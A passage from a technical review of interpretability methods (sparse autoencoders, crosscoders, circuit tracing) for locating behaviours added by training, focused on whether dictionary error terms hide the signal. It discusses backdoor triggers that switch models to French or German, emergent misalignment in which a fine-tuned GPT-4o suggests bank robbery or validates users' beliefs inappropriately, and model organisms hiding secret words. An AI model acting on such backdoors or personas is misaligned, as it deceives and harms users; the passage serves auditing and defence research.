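Two earlier studies used activation patching to trace the Gaperon triggers through the model. This method involves running the model once with the trigger and once with a corrupted version of it, then copying one component's activation from the first run into the second. If the model's preference for French returns, that component carries information about the trigger.

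In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used this method to find the ten attention heads most important for each trigger and the ten most important for continuing ordinary text in French or German. For the same language, the two sets shared three to six heads, depending on the model, while random sets would rarely share any. The triggers therefore work partly through components the model already uses for language.

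Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, mapped the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. Their score is the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words, written LD, and the effect of patching a component is

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt)

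where "clean" means the run with the trigger intact. The model has 32 layers, numbered from 0. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last of them. Many heads share this work, and none accounts for more than about 3 percent of the effect. The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers, where no feed-forward block adds to it. At layer 31, the final feed-forward block turns it into a preference for French words, and this step accounts for about 62 percent of the effect.

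Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer but labelled triggered prompts as English from about layer 17 to layer 26. Yet corrupting the last trigger token at any single layer almost completely removed the switch to French. The model was therefore using a signal that the probes couldn't detect.

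They conclude that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural French direction. The evidence for this geometry is weaker than that for the path, because their sentence pairs did not yield a single consistent French direction after layer 5. A signal that one probe fails to detect may also be present in an SAE's features, since the probe reads only one direction and the SAE has tens of thousands.

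Because the signal passes through a single position, a null result in the SAE experiments is much less likely to mean that the signal reached the output through other tokens. That explanation may still be possible, since attention at layer 17 also seemed to contribute (22 percent, with a large spread between prompts). The map covers only the French trigger, because the model had seen too little German for the same analysis to work. Kulumba and colleagues also warn that backdoors added by fine-tuning may form different circuits.

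### Three training sets and a validity rule

Antoun and colleagues trained their main SAEs on activations from layers 15 and 26 of the same model, using 4 billion tokens of text resembling its pretraining data. They prepared one version of the data with no triggered examples, one with about 0.02 percent, and one with about 1 percent. At roughly 1,000 tokens per example, the last two contain about 800 and 40,000 triggered examples. Learning a trigger feature therefore reduces the training loss about 50 times as much on the 1 percent set as on the 0.02 percent set.

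To find features specific to the trigger, the researchers compared activations at the last trigger token with activations on translation requests and ordinary documents. The translation requests helped exclude features that respond to French in general. They ranked features by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a feature's activations that fall on triggers) and recall (the share of triggers that activate the feature). They then ablated the top ten features together.

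The test used 100 English prompts with the trigger appended, and an automatic classifier identified the language of each continuation. Their ablation deletes the error term, so they measured the drop from the switching rate with the full reconstruction, r_SAE, to the rate after ablation:

drop = max(0, r_SAE − r_ablated), reported only if r_SAE ≥ 0.5

The cases that fail this condition, where the language switch disappears before any feature is removed, are the ones to check for a signal in the error term. If a model still switches language after a valid ablation, the error term at that site can't be the reason, because the ablation has deleted it. The signal must be in the remaining features or, for SAEs on attention and feed-forward outputs, must bypass the site through the residual stream.

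### Suppressing the switch

The clearest suppression came from an SAE on the residual stream at layer 15, trained on the 1 percent set. With its reconstruction in place, the model switched to French on 82 percent of prompts with the French trigger, and ablating the ten features reduced this to 3 percent. For German, the rate fell from 92 percent to zero. After ablation, the model continued in English on 89 and 97 percent of these prompts, respectively, so the ablation didn't just make it produce nonsense. Because this SAE was among the best of several, its results on new prompts would probably be slightly weaker.

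The table shows the largest valid drop for each training set with JumpReLU, the main SAE design. For the trigger-free SAEs at layer 15, it shows the switching rate after the splice instead, because the runs that Antoun and colleagues report failed the rule.

| Triggers in SAE training data | French, layer 15 | German, layer 15 | French, layer 26 | German, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | invalid (splice leaves 0.16) | invalid (splice leaves 0) | 0.36 | 0.53 |
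| About 0.02% | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| About 1% | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.73 |

At layer 15, suppression improved with more triggers in the training data. The SAEs trained on the 0.02 percent set contained a feature that detected the German trigger with an F1 of 0.946, but the best valid ablation lowered the switching rate by only 0.02. An investigator with only these SAEs might have concluded that layer 15 had no mechanism to suppress, although the 1 percent SAE shows that it did. The cause of the weak suppression isn't clear, because the table takes the best result from all three sites. The SAEs on the residual stream may have passed the rule and had no effect, or they may have failed it.

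The strong result with the 1 percent SAE shows that the reconstruction contains enough of the signal to cause the switch, and that the switch depends on the ablated features once the error term is removed. But the intact model keeps the error term, and if that term holds another copy of the signal, the model might still switch when the same features are ablated.

### Features that detect the trigger without controlling it

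Antoun and colleagues call a feature a detector if it has a high F1 score, and a causal handle only if ablating it suppresses the switch or adding its direction to an ordinary prompt causes one. With the 1 percent set, SAEs at all three sites of layer 15 had perfect or near-perfect detectors for the French trigger, but only those on the residual stream had causal handles.

| Site at layer 15 | Best F1 | Best French rate from steering | Largest valid drop |
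|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.000 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Feed-forward output | 1.000 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Residual stream | 1.000 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The circuit explains most of this difference. By layer 15 the signal is already in the residual stream, and that layer's attention and feed-forward blocks only add to the stream. Removing a feature from their output therefore leaves the existing signal in place. A feature at this layer can reliably show that the trigger is present even though the model can switch without it.

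Layer 31 also gives a null result, but the error term does not explain it. Three candidate features ranked among the 20 most influential on most prompts according to the model's gradients. Ablating all three did not lower the French rate, which went from 0.71 to 0.77, and steering with any of them produced French at most 3 percent of the time. Antoun and colleagues argue that by this layer the model has turned the trigger signal into an ordinary preference for French words. The error term was already gone, so other features in the reconstruction must have been enough to express that preference.

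An SAE can also have a feature that detects the trigger even though its reconstruction loses the behaviour. At layer 15, two residual-stream SAEs trained on the 1 percent set with a stricter sparsity setting had features that detected both triggers with an F1 of 1.000. But splicing in their reconstructions reduced the French rate to zero in both cases, and the German rate to 0.11 and 0.33. A feature can detect the trigger just by being active at the right times, but the reconstruction causes the switch only if it also reproduces the signal's direction and strength well enough for later layers to respond.

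Antoun and colleagues label the stricter setting L0 = 5, which is probably the weight of the sparsity penalty rather than a count of five active features per token. Decode Research's *training saes*, documentation for the software they used, describes such a coefficient for JumpReLU SAEs. ALMAnaCH's *Gaperon Scope*, the public release of the dictionaries, lists the corresponding value in folder names alongside training settings such as the learning rate. A heavier penalty would leave more of each activation in the error term, which fits the loss of the switch. If the label were a count, the SAEs labelled L0 = 1 would have fewer active features and should have preserved the behaviour less well, but they preserved it much better.

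### When the dictionary has never seen the trigger

An auditor who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger and may have access only to publicly released SAEs. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses such SAEs to compare a clean model with a backdoored one on the same triggered prompts, and selects the features whose activations differ most. This comparison can find only the part of a backdoor that the SAE features represent. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* acknowledges a similar risk in its own analysis, because SAEs with higher reconstruction error may miss directions relevant to the behaviour.

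Steering with one residual-stream feature from the trigger-free SAEs at layer 15 made the model continue ordinary English prompts in French 91 percent of the time, and steering with another made it continue in German 93 percent of the time. But when Antoun and colleagues spliced in the reconstructions from the same SAEs, the triggers produced French on only 16 percent of prompts and never produced German. An auditor could therefore find a feature that makes the model write German and still miss whatever makes the German trigger work, because the SAE's reconstruction loses it.

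Steering keeps the error term, so it avoids the damage the splice causes. Steering at layer 15 can push the model into either language, but this doesn't show that the trigger uses the same directions.

In the layer-15 and layer-26 SAEs trained with triggers, steering produced German at most 7 percent of the time, but a trigger-free SAE reached 93 percent in the same model. This also casts doubt on Antoun and colleagues' explanation that the low rates result from the small amount of German in pretraining. More likely, ranking by F1 favours trigger features over features that produce German when an SAE has learned trigger features.

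At layer 26, the trigger-free SAEs preserved much more of the switch. With the reconstruction, the French rate was 0.75 and the German rate was 0.92, and ablation reduced both to 0.39. For French, the drop was larger than with either set of trigger-trained SAEs at that layer. The features were poor detectors (the best French F1 was 0.17), so good detection isn't necessary for partial control. Language probes miss the French signal around this layer, but the reconstruction evidently contains enough of it to cause the switch, so a failed probe is not evidence that a signal lies in the error term.

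It is unclear why the reconstruction loses the trigger at layer 15 but not at layer 26. By layer 26, the model may have moved the signal closer to its ordinary representation of language. Attention at layer 17 may also matter, because a splice at layer 15 can disturb what it reads from the trigger tokens, while a splice at layer 26 happens after that attention has run.

### Whether the error term carried the signal

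The splice removes only the error term, so the loss of switching at layer 15 shows that the triggered behaviour depends on something in that term for the trigger-free SAEs. The simplest explanation is that training did not reward these SAEs for learning the trigger signal, so much of it stayed in the error term. The better results with the 1 percent set support this, as does the suppression at layer 15, which improved as the training data included more triggers.

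However, the comparison may not isolate the effect of the training data. The 1 percent SAEs with the stricter setting also lost the trigger, and Antoun and colleagues don't state which setting the two trigger-free runs used. If they used the stricter one, the heavy penalty could explain the loss on its own. Antoun and colleagues also chose to report these two runs because they steered well, and other trigger-free SAEs at layer 15 may have preserved the switch better. A fair comparison would use SAEs of the same width and sparsity that differ only in the number of triggers in their training data.

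Alternatively, the splice may have damaged generation in general. The error term could contain information that the model needs to write fluent French or German, whatever prompts it to do so. German would be especially vulnerable because it made up less than 1 percent of the pretraining data. The classifier's rates can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model that ignores the trigger and continues in good English gets the same score as one that produces nonsense. Other splices worked, including the trigger-free ones at layer 26, so replacing activations doesn't always break the model, but each SAE leaves out different information.

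The obvious control is to use the same splice on ordinary French and German prompts. If the model continues French texts in French as often as before, but responds to the French trigger only 16 percent of the time, general damage to its French is unlikely to explain the low rate. If it also stops continuing French texts in French, the result is little evidence about the trigger. The researchers should also check whether the continuations are fluent and whether the splice increases the loss on ordinary English text.

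The other missing control is error-preserving ablation, which would set chosen features of a trigger-free SAE to zero at layer 15 while keeping the error term. If the model still switched at close to its normal rate, this would be the misleading null result in question, since the splice has already shown that the behaviour depends on the error term. If it stopped switching, the features would be necessary too, and the trigger might need both the features and the error term. For their gradient analysis, Antoun and colleagues already ran the model with the reconstruction and the error term added together, which leaves its output unchanged. They would only need to set the chosen features to zero in that run.

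The circuit also allows a more precise test. The researcher could splice in the reconstruction at every token but restore the error term at the last trigger token, where the French signal travels. If switching returned, the missing information would be at that position, and damage at the other tokens could not explain the original loss. To test whether the effect depends on the trigger, the researcher could restore an error term of the same size from an untriggered prompt, or run the swap test described earlier with triggered and untriggered prompts in place of two models.

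## Interventions on chat-tuned, reinforcement-trained and misaligned models

Antoun and colleagues knew the trigger in advance, but investigators of most fine-tuned models know at best that the behaviour has changed. They usually begin with model diffing, comparing a model's activations before and after training, and then intervene on the features that changed most. Some of these interventions had large effects, which is good evidence that features can carry at least part of a fine-tuned behaviour. Few of the studies also intervened on the error term.

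### How a crosscoder can push a feature into the error

In the first of the two types of crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained, each feature j gets its activation from the base activation x_B and the chat activation x_F together:

z_j = ReLU(u_j · x_B + v_j · x_F + c_j)

Here u_j and v_j are learned encoder vectors and c_j is a bias. The crosscoder then reconstructs each activation with separate directions:

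x̂_B = b_B + Σⱼ z_j d_{B,j}

x̂_F = b_F + Σⱼ z_j d_{F,j}

Each model has its own error term, ε_B or ε_F. If the base direction d_{B,j} has length zero, the feature contributes only to the chat model. Earlier researchers interpreted these "chat-only" features as concepts that chat-tuning had added.

The L1 penalty used in training makes this inference unreliable. It adds up the lengths of the two directions:

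λ Σⱼ z_j (‖d_{B,j}‖ + ‖d_{F,j}‖)

The crosscoder's L1 penalty applies separately to each model's contribution, so by the earlier rule each contribution shrinks by λ/2, or to zero if its true strength is at most λ/2. Suppose λ is 0.8 and a concept, whenever it appears, has strength 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. The chat contribution is then 0.6 and the base contribution is zero. The feature looks chat-only even though the base model uses the concept too, and the base model's 0.3 ends up in ε_B. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

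An ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end would have much less of this problem, because it would penalise the length of the joined direction. If the chat part has length 1 and the base part 0.1, the joined direction has length 1.005, so dropping the base part reduces the penalty by only 0.005, compared with 0.1 in the crosscoder.

A second artefact, latent decoupling, leaves the signal in the reconstruction. The crosscoder represents one shared concept with two features, one chat-only and one base-only, without increasing the L1 penalty. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

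To detect both artefacts, they introduced latent scaling, which measures how much of a chat-only feature is present in the base model after all. For a target vector y on each token, it finds the multiple β of the feature's chat contribution that fits y best:

β = Σ z_j (d_{F,j} · y) / (‖d_{F,j}‖² Σ z_j²)

The sums run over tokens. The test for shrinkage uses the two models' error terms as targets, with feature j left out of the reconstruction so that its contribution appears in the error. The error ratio, ν_ε, is the base β divided by the chat β. In the example it is 0.3, the concept's strength in the base model relative to the chat model. A similar ratio for the reconstructions, ν_r, is used to detect decoupling. Minder and colleagues count a feature as truly chat-specific only if ν_ε is below 0.2 and ν_r is below 0.5, so the feature in the example does not qualify.

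Of the 73,728 features in the L1 crosscoder, 3,176 looked chat-only by the lengths of their directions, but most of these failed the test. The second type of crosscoder, BatchTopK, keeps the strongest features across a batch of tokens, an average of k per token, and sets the others to zero. It has no penalty on length, so a small base direction adds no penalty if the feature is already active. Only 134 of its features looked chat-only, and most of them passed. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers propose a different remedy: reducing the sparsity penalty on a small set of designated shared features.

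Latent scaling can find a signal in the base model's error only if the crosscoder already has a chat direction to look for, so it misses any signal that has no feature in either model. BatchTopK fixed most of the false labels and explained somewhat more of the variance (87.6 percent against 84.4), but the hybrid activations described earlier closed almost the same share of the gap with both types of crosscoder. Shrinkage therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason the error terms carry so much of the chat model's behaviour.

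### Which features bring back chat behaviour

Minder and colleagues also built hybrids with only some of the features. They added the chat contributions of a set S to the base activation,

x_B + Σ_{j∈S} z_j d_{F,j}

and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. They ranked 3,176 features in each crosscoder by how specific they seemed to the chat model, then inserted the top half or the bottom half.

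With BatchTopK, all the features together closed 78 percent of the gap in predictions on the first nine tokens measured. The top half by direction length, about 1,600 features or roughly 2 percent of the dictionary, closed 50 percent, and the bottom half closed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not help, and the bottom half did slightly better than the top half on these tokens. Ranking by latent scaling instead nearly matched the BatchTopK result. An investigator who ranked the L1 crosscoder's features by direction length would have picked the wrong ones, and could have got a weak result even if the error term was not responsible.

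Many of these features are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. When Minder and colleagues inserted the chat model's complete activations at the template tokens only, the resulting predictions were at least as close to the chat model's as those obtained with the top half of features. But a complete activation includes the error term, so this result doesn't show whether the reconstruction or the error was responsible. Repeating the swap of reconstruction and error at just these tokens would be an easy way to find out.

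One BatchTopK feature is active on requests for harmful instructions, and steering with it made the model refuse to explain how to make cheese. The feature's direction is therefore enough to cause a refusal, though the model may not need it to refuse a harmful request.

### Reinforcement learning: a null result and a positive one

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its outputs instead of giving it text to imitate. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model samples several answers to each problem, and training makes those with above-average reward more likely. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained on mathematics using GRPO and LoRA adapters. They trained crosscoders on the pair and selected features that scored as specific to one model.

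Retraining the crosscoders from different random starts produced similar features, which would normally suggest that the features are real. But in 100 paired comparisons, ablating them had no detectably greater effect on the task than a random ablation of matched size. Two control experiments suggest this is because the score responds to any systematic difference between the crosscoder's two sides, whether or not training caused it. When both sides received identical base activations, no feature scored highly in any of 12 crosscoders. When they received different halves of the base model's data, 50 to 200 times as many features scored highly as in the real comparison, and these features were about as reproducible.

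This is a well-controlled null result, but it doesn't show where the mechanism is. The abstract describes no test of the error term, so the mechanism could be in the error term, in features that the score missed, or at another layer. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. If the two kinds of ablation gave different outcomes on 20 of 100 problems, one kind would have to do worse on at least 15 of those 20 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

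The score may have picked the wrong features. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 mathematics problems, once with reinforcement learning (GRPO) and once by imitating a stronger model's solutions. Imitation produced many features specific to the trained model, while GRPO produced few and mostly kept the base model's features. If reinforcement learning mainly changes when a model uses features it already has, a search for model-specific features will miss the ones that matter.

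For each of five question-answering tasks, Shi and colleagues collected the questions that the GRPO model answered correctly and the base model answered wrongly. They identified the features whose activation at the last token rose most on these questions, and kept those that qualified on all five tasks. This left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one. They set these features to zero in the GRPO model, and in a separate test fixed them at a high value in the base model. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. They did not use the last two tasks in the table to select features.

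| Task | Correct by guessing | Zeroed, Qwen3-4B | Zeroed, Qwen2.5-7B | Amplified, Qwen3-4B | Amplified, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | 20–25% | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | 25% | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | about 25% | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
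| LogiQA | 25% | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | 50% | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

The choice of questions makes these effects look larger than they are. The GRPO model starts at 100 percent on these questions and the base model at zero, so any disturbance that changes answers can only lower the GRPO model's score and raise the base model's. On both new tasks, the gains from amplification were no larger than random guessing would produce. The gains on SciQ were well above that level, so amplification probably did more there than change answers at random.

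Shi and colleagues don't compare their zeroing results with the effect of zeroing random features of similar activation, which would be the most useful comparison. They also don't say whether the ablation kept the error term, so some of the loss could come from deleting it. The study is therefore moderate evidence that features carry part of what GRPO added. It doesn't contradict the null result of Fujisawa and Kondo, who tested different features against a stricter control.

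### A behaviour that improves without the error term

Deleting the error term can strengthen a trained behaviour. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained with reinforcement learning to call software tools. They trained 48 crosscoders on this model and its base. The trained model named a correct tool on 19 percent of the test prompts. Replacing its activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction raised this to 50.1 percent on average, with an increase for all 48 crosscoders.

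The reconstruction was therefore sufficient for this behaviour, and something in the error term may have interfered with it. Shportko and colleagues suggest that keeping only the strongest features removes noise. Alternatively, the reconstruction may pull activations towards typical examples of tool use, because half of the crosscoders' training samples came from the tool-use dataset. Testing crosscoders trained only on general text would help to distinguish these explanations. As with the SAEs discussed earlier, reconstruction error predicted behaviour poorly, with a correlation of only 0.08 between a crosscoder's training error and the improvement.

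They also amplified single features by replacing the activation x with

x + (α − 1) z_j d_{F,j}

At layer 13, multiplying one feature by α = 32 raised correct tool choice by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. This was the best of many settings and was not repeated on new prompts, so the true effect is probably smaller. Setting α to zero would ablate the feature while preserving the reconstruction error, but the paper reports only amplification.

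### Emergent misalignment and existing personas

The clearest success for a base dictionary concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. The model then suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Training on bad advice in other fields or on insecure code had similar effects, as did reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers.

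Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the base model's activations on pretraining data. They applied it to GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning, on 44 prompts designed to elicit misaligned answers, and selected the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most. They then steered with each feature, limiting the strength so that no more than 10 percent of the answers became incoherent. Ten features stood out because adding their directions made the original GPT-4o misaligned and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

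The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Several other features relate to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues infer that the model learns such personas during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens them because the training answers are more likely when the model adopts a character who gives bad advice. That character also behaves badly in other ways, so the model's misbehaviour spreads beyond the advice it was trained on.

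If this is right, it also explains why a base dictionary was good enough. Suppose fine-tuning strengthens an existing concept by an amount c, so that the model's activation changes by c d_j. If feature j is active and its encoder measures the increase correctly, the feature's activation rises by c and the error term doesn't change. Villains and sarcastic speakers are common in pretraining text, so a base SAE would probably have learned features for them, but not for an invented trigger phrase. *Feature Drift*, by Galichin and colleagues, describes this kind of reuse of existing features.

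The toxic persona feature was also a more sensitive measure than the model's answers. Its activation rose noticeably when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

But steering doesn't show that the features carry the whole effect. In the earlier example, the behaviour needs a strength of 5 and gets 3 from a feature and 7 from the error term. Ablating the feature leaves 7, so the behaviour continues. Steering that subtracts 8 units of the feature's direction leaves only 2, so the behaviour stops. Steering can also work with a direction that plays no part in the original mechanism but has the opposite effect on later layers. And because Wang and colleagues chose candidate features by how much their activation rose, their method could not have found a change confined to the error term.

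They acknowledge that this was a fairly easy audit. They already knew about the misbehaviour and could easily reproduce it, the fine-tuning was brief, and the training data were so narrow that misalignment was likely to be among the most prominent changes in the activations.

### What ablation of persona features leaves behind

A smaller project, *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), tried ablation as well as steering on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Its SAEs were trained on the versions of the models from before this fine-tuning, but about 0.5 percent of the SAEs' training data consisted of misalignment examples. This makes them a less strict test than SAEs trained without any examples of the behaviour.

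The project computed the average change in activation at the last prompt token and found the 200 features whose directions were closest to it. From these, it selected ten features per model that seemed relevant to misalignment and set them to zero at a single layer. On eight questions with 64 answers each, misaligned answers became significantly less common and the models remained coherent. Some misalignment remained, and the write-up concludes that these features "do not capture the full story".

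For Llama, the ten ablated directions had cosine similarities between 0.079 and 0.134 with the average change. If the directions were orthogonal, they would together account for about 11 percent of the change's squared length, which is the sum of the squared cosines. The figure for Qwen is about 9 percent. The directions probably overlap, which would make the true share smaller. Surprisingly, removing so little had a clear effect. The other 90 percent or so may lie in the remaining 131,000 features, in the error term, or in both, and much of it may have nothing to do with misalignment. The natural next step would be to ablate all the features that changed while keeping the error term.

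Many of the ten Llama features also became more active after fine-tuning on good medical advice, so some of the rise must come from the topic or format of the data. To find features more specific to the harmful training, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) designs its comparison so that shifts due to the training domain alone cancel out. It then takes the 200 features per domain with the largest remaining increase as candidates.

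### Attribution that includes part of the error

Features that change most during fine-tuning need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore rank features by an estimate of their effect on the output. They take pairs of good and bad answers that one model gave to the same prompt, so they don't need a base model for comparison. For each answer, they compute the gradient g of the model's loss on that answer with respect to the activation x. The attribution of feature i is

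δ_i = −(g · d_i) ((x − x̄) · d_i)

where x̄ is the average activation over many prompts. A positive value means that moving x back to its average along d_i would make the answer less likely. They average over tokens, subtract the attribution for the good answer from that for the bad one, and rank features by the difference.

Attribution and change in activation were compared as ways of ranking features, using 35 pairs of answers for a model trained to give inaccurate health information and 148 pairs for one that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. In both cases, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by change in activation, and their average effect was larger. The same feature came first for both models. It is most active on heated political argument, and steering with it raised misalignment by 53 percent and inappropriate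 validation by 40 percent. This suggests the two behaviours share part of a mechanism, though a feature linked to such provocative text might disrupt many kinds of good conduct.

The formula uses the whole activation and ignores the SAE's encoder. For a direction of length one, the second factor splits into four parts:

(x − x̄) · d_i = z_i + Σ_{j≠i} z_j (d_j · d_i) + ε · d_i + (b − x̄) · d_i

Error-preserving ablation of feature i removes only the first part, z_i. Attribution also counts what other features and the error term contribute along the same direction. In the example with 3 units from a feature and 7 from the error term, it counts all 10 (if the average along that direction is zero). Attribution is therefore better than a comparison of feature activations at detecting signals that the encoder missed, but ablating a feature with high attribution can still give a null result.

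Separating the feature's own effect from the effect of the error along its direction would take little extra work. The product −(g · d_i) z_i estimates the first, and −(g · d_i)(ε · d_i) estimates the second. The same gradient also gives −g · ε, which estimates the effect of the whole error term. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't report this split, so their results identify directions that influence the behaviour without showing how much of the signal the features capture. All of these estimates assume that the gradient stays roughly constant over the change, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that the approximation can be poor when it doesn't.

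### Reading the change without a dictionary

An investigator who suspects that a dictionary has missed the signal can examine the activation difference directly. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* for 33 model organisms built from seven models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some had been trained on synthetic documents containing false facts. Others gave harmful advice, hid a secret word in a guessing game, or had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

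For each organism, they ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They interpreted these averages in two main ways. Patchscope inserts the average difference into a model's activations on a simple prompt and records which tokens the model predicts next. Steering adds the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions. A model trained on false facts about baking produced words such as "Culinary" under Patchscope, and when steered, it answered a request for a joke with baking instructions.

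An agent based on GPT-5 was given the results to test whether they help an investigator work out what the fine-tuning was for. It identified the broad purpose for 91 percent of organisms with up to five prompts to the models, and for 82 percent with no prompts. An agent without the results managed 39 percent with 50 prompts.

The average difference is the sum of the average change in the reconstruction (Δx̂) and the average change in the error (Δε). It can therefore reveal a signal that no feature represents, so the result doesn't show whether a base dictionary would have captured the signal. Applying Patchscope to each average separately would answer that. If only the average of Δε produced words about baking, the features would have missed the topic.

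A shift that is roughly the same on every token will probably cause trouble. A base dictionary's bias fits the base model's average activation, so the dictionary can represent the shift only by keeping some features active, or more active, on nearly every token. Whatever the features don't represent stays in the error term. An SAE trained on the fine-tuned model could instead absorb the shift into its bias, and then neither ablating features nor deleting the error term would remove it.

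The researchers also tested whether the shift matters to the model. They replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along the average difference with the base model's component:

P x_B + (I − P) x_F

Here P projects onto the average difference and I is the identity matrix. This replacement made all three fine-tuned models tested worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Replacing components along differences between random pairs of real activations usually had little effect. Replacing the component along the average difference made two of the three models better at predicting web text, so the shift appears to be a form of overfitting. Like the projection used to study refusal, this operation removes a direction from both the features and the error, so it shows that the shift affects the output but doesn't show which part of the activation carries the shift.

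Fine-tuning may leave easily readable traces only when it is narrow. Ordinary chat-tuning left little or no readable trace, and mixing web text into the training data weakened the traces even at one web text for every ten fine-tuning samples. With equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning in any setting. Mixing sometimes also made the model learn the false facts less well, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B, so part of the weakening in the traces reflects weaker training.

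The researchers warn that narrowly trained model organisms may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader post-training. The same concern applies to much of the work on emergent misalignment, since a strong, uniform change should be easier to find with almost any method. Model organisms trained on mixed data, and confirmed to still show the behaviour, would be a fairer test of what dictionaries trained on the base model miss.

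## Circuit methods that keep the error as a node

Circuit methods follow a behaviour through many layers, whereas most of the interventions described so far act on chosen features at one layer. They represent the model's computation as a graph in which the nodes are features and the edges show how strongly one feature affects another. Features don't account for all of an activation, so two widely used methods add an error node for the remainder at each layer and token position. They score these nodes the same way as features, which lets an investigator see where a behaviour depends on something the dictionary missed. Most of the detailed evidence comes from skills such as grammar, not from behaviours added by fine-tuning.

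### Sparse feature circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) builds such graphs from SAEs for the attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. It writes each activation as a sum of features plus an error term, and treats every feature activation and every error term at a given token position as a node.

The method needs pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a score m for the behaviour. For this pair, m could be log P(are) − log P(is). The researcher runs the model on one prompt (the clean one), but forces a single node to take the value it has on the other (the patch). The resulting change in m is the node's indirect effect:

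IE(a) = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

Measuring this directly takes a separate run for every node, which is too slow for a graph with many thousands of them. Attribution patching estimates the effect from the gradient of m at the node's clean value:

IE_atp(a) = ∇_a m · (a_patch − a_clean)

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all nodes at once. A slower approximation, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over N = 10 points between the two values:

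IE_ig(a) = (1/N) Σ_α ∇_a m(α a_clean + (1 − α) a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean)

Here α takes the values 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9.

Attribution patching and integrated gradients can give very different estimates when a behaviour depends on a threshold. Suppose a node's value a is 0 on the clean prompt and 3 on the patch prompt, and m = 2 × max(0, a − 1). The true effect is 4, but attribution patching estimates zero because the gradient at a = 0 is zero. With integrated gradients, seven of the ten points lie above the threshold, so the average gradient is 1.4 and the estimate is 4.2. Attribution patching from an untriggered prompt could therefore miss such a trigger. Starting from the triggered prompt is safer, since it gives an estimate of −6 when the true effect is −4.

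Marks and colleagues found attribution patching accurate for features and errors, except in the first feed-forward block and the early residual stream, where it underestimated effects. They therefore used integrated gradients. They averaged each node's score over many prompt pairs, kept the nodes whose absolute score exceeded a threshold, and then scored and filtered the edges with a similar approximation. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, note that intervening on every edge separately scales poorly with model size, which is why gradient-based estimates are common for edges too.

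An error node needs more care than a feature node because it is a whole vector with a single score. If the vector contains one signal that raises the metric m by 2 and another that lowers it by 2, the score is zero and the threshold removes the node. The score is also zero if the error is the same on both prompts. This is a risk with fine-tuned models, because narrow fine-tuning can add nearly the same shift to every token, and comparing two prompts cancels that shift. An investigator could detect the shift by running the fine-tuned and base models on the same prompt and using the base model's error as the patch.

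### Removing the error nodes

To check a circuit C, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value over the dataset, which is called mean ablation. They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

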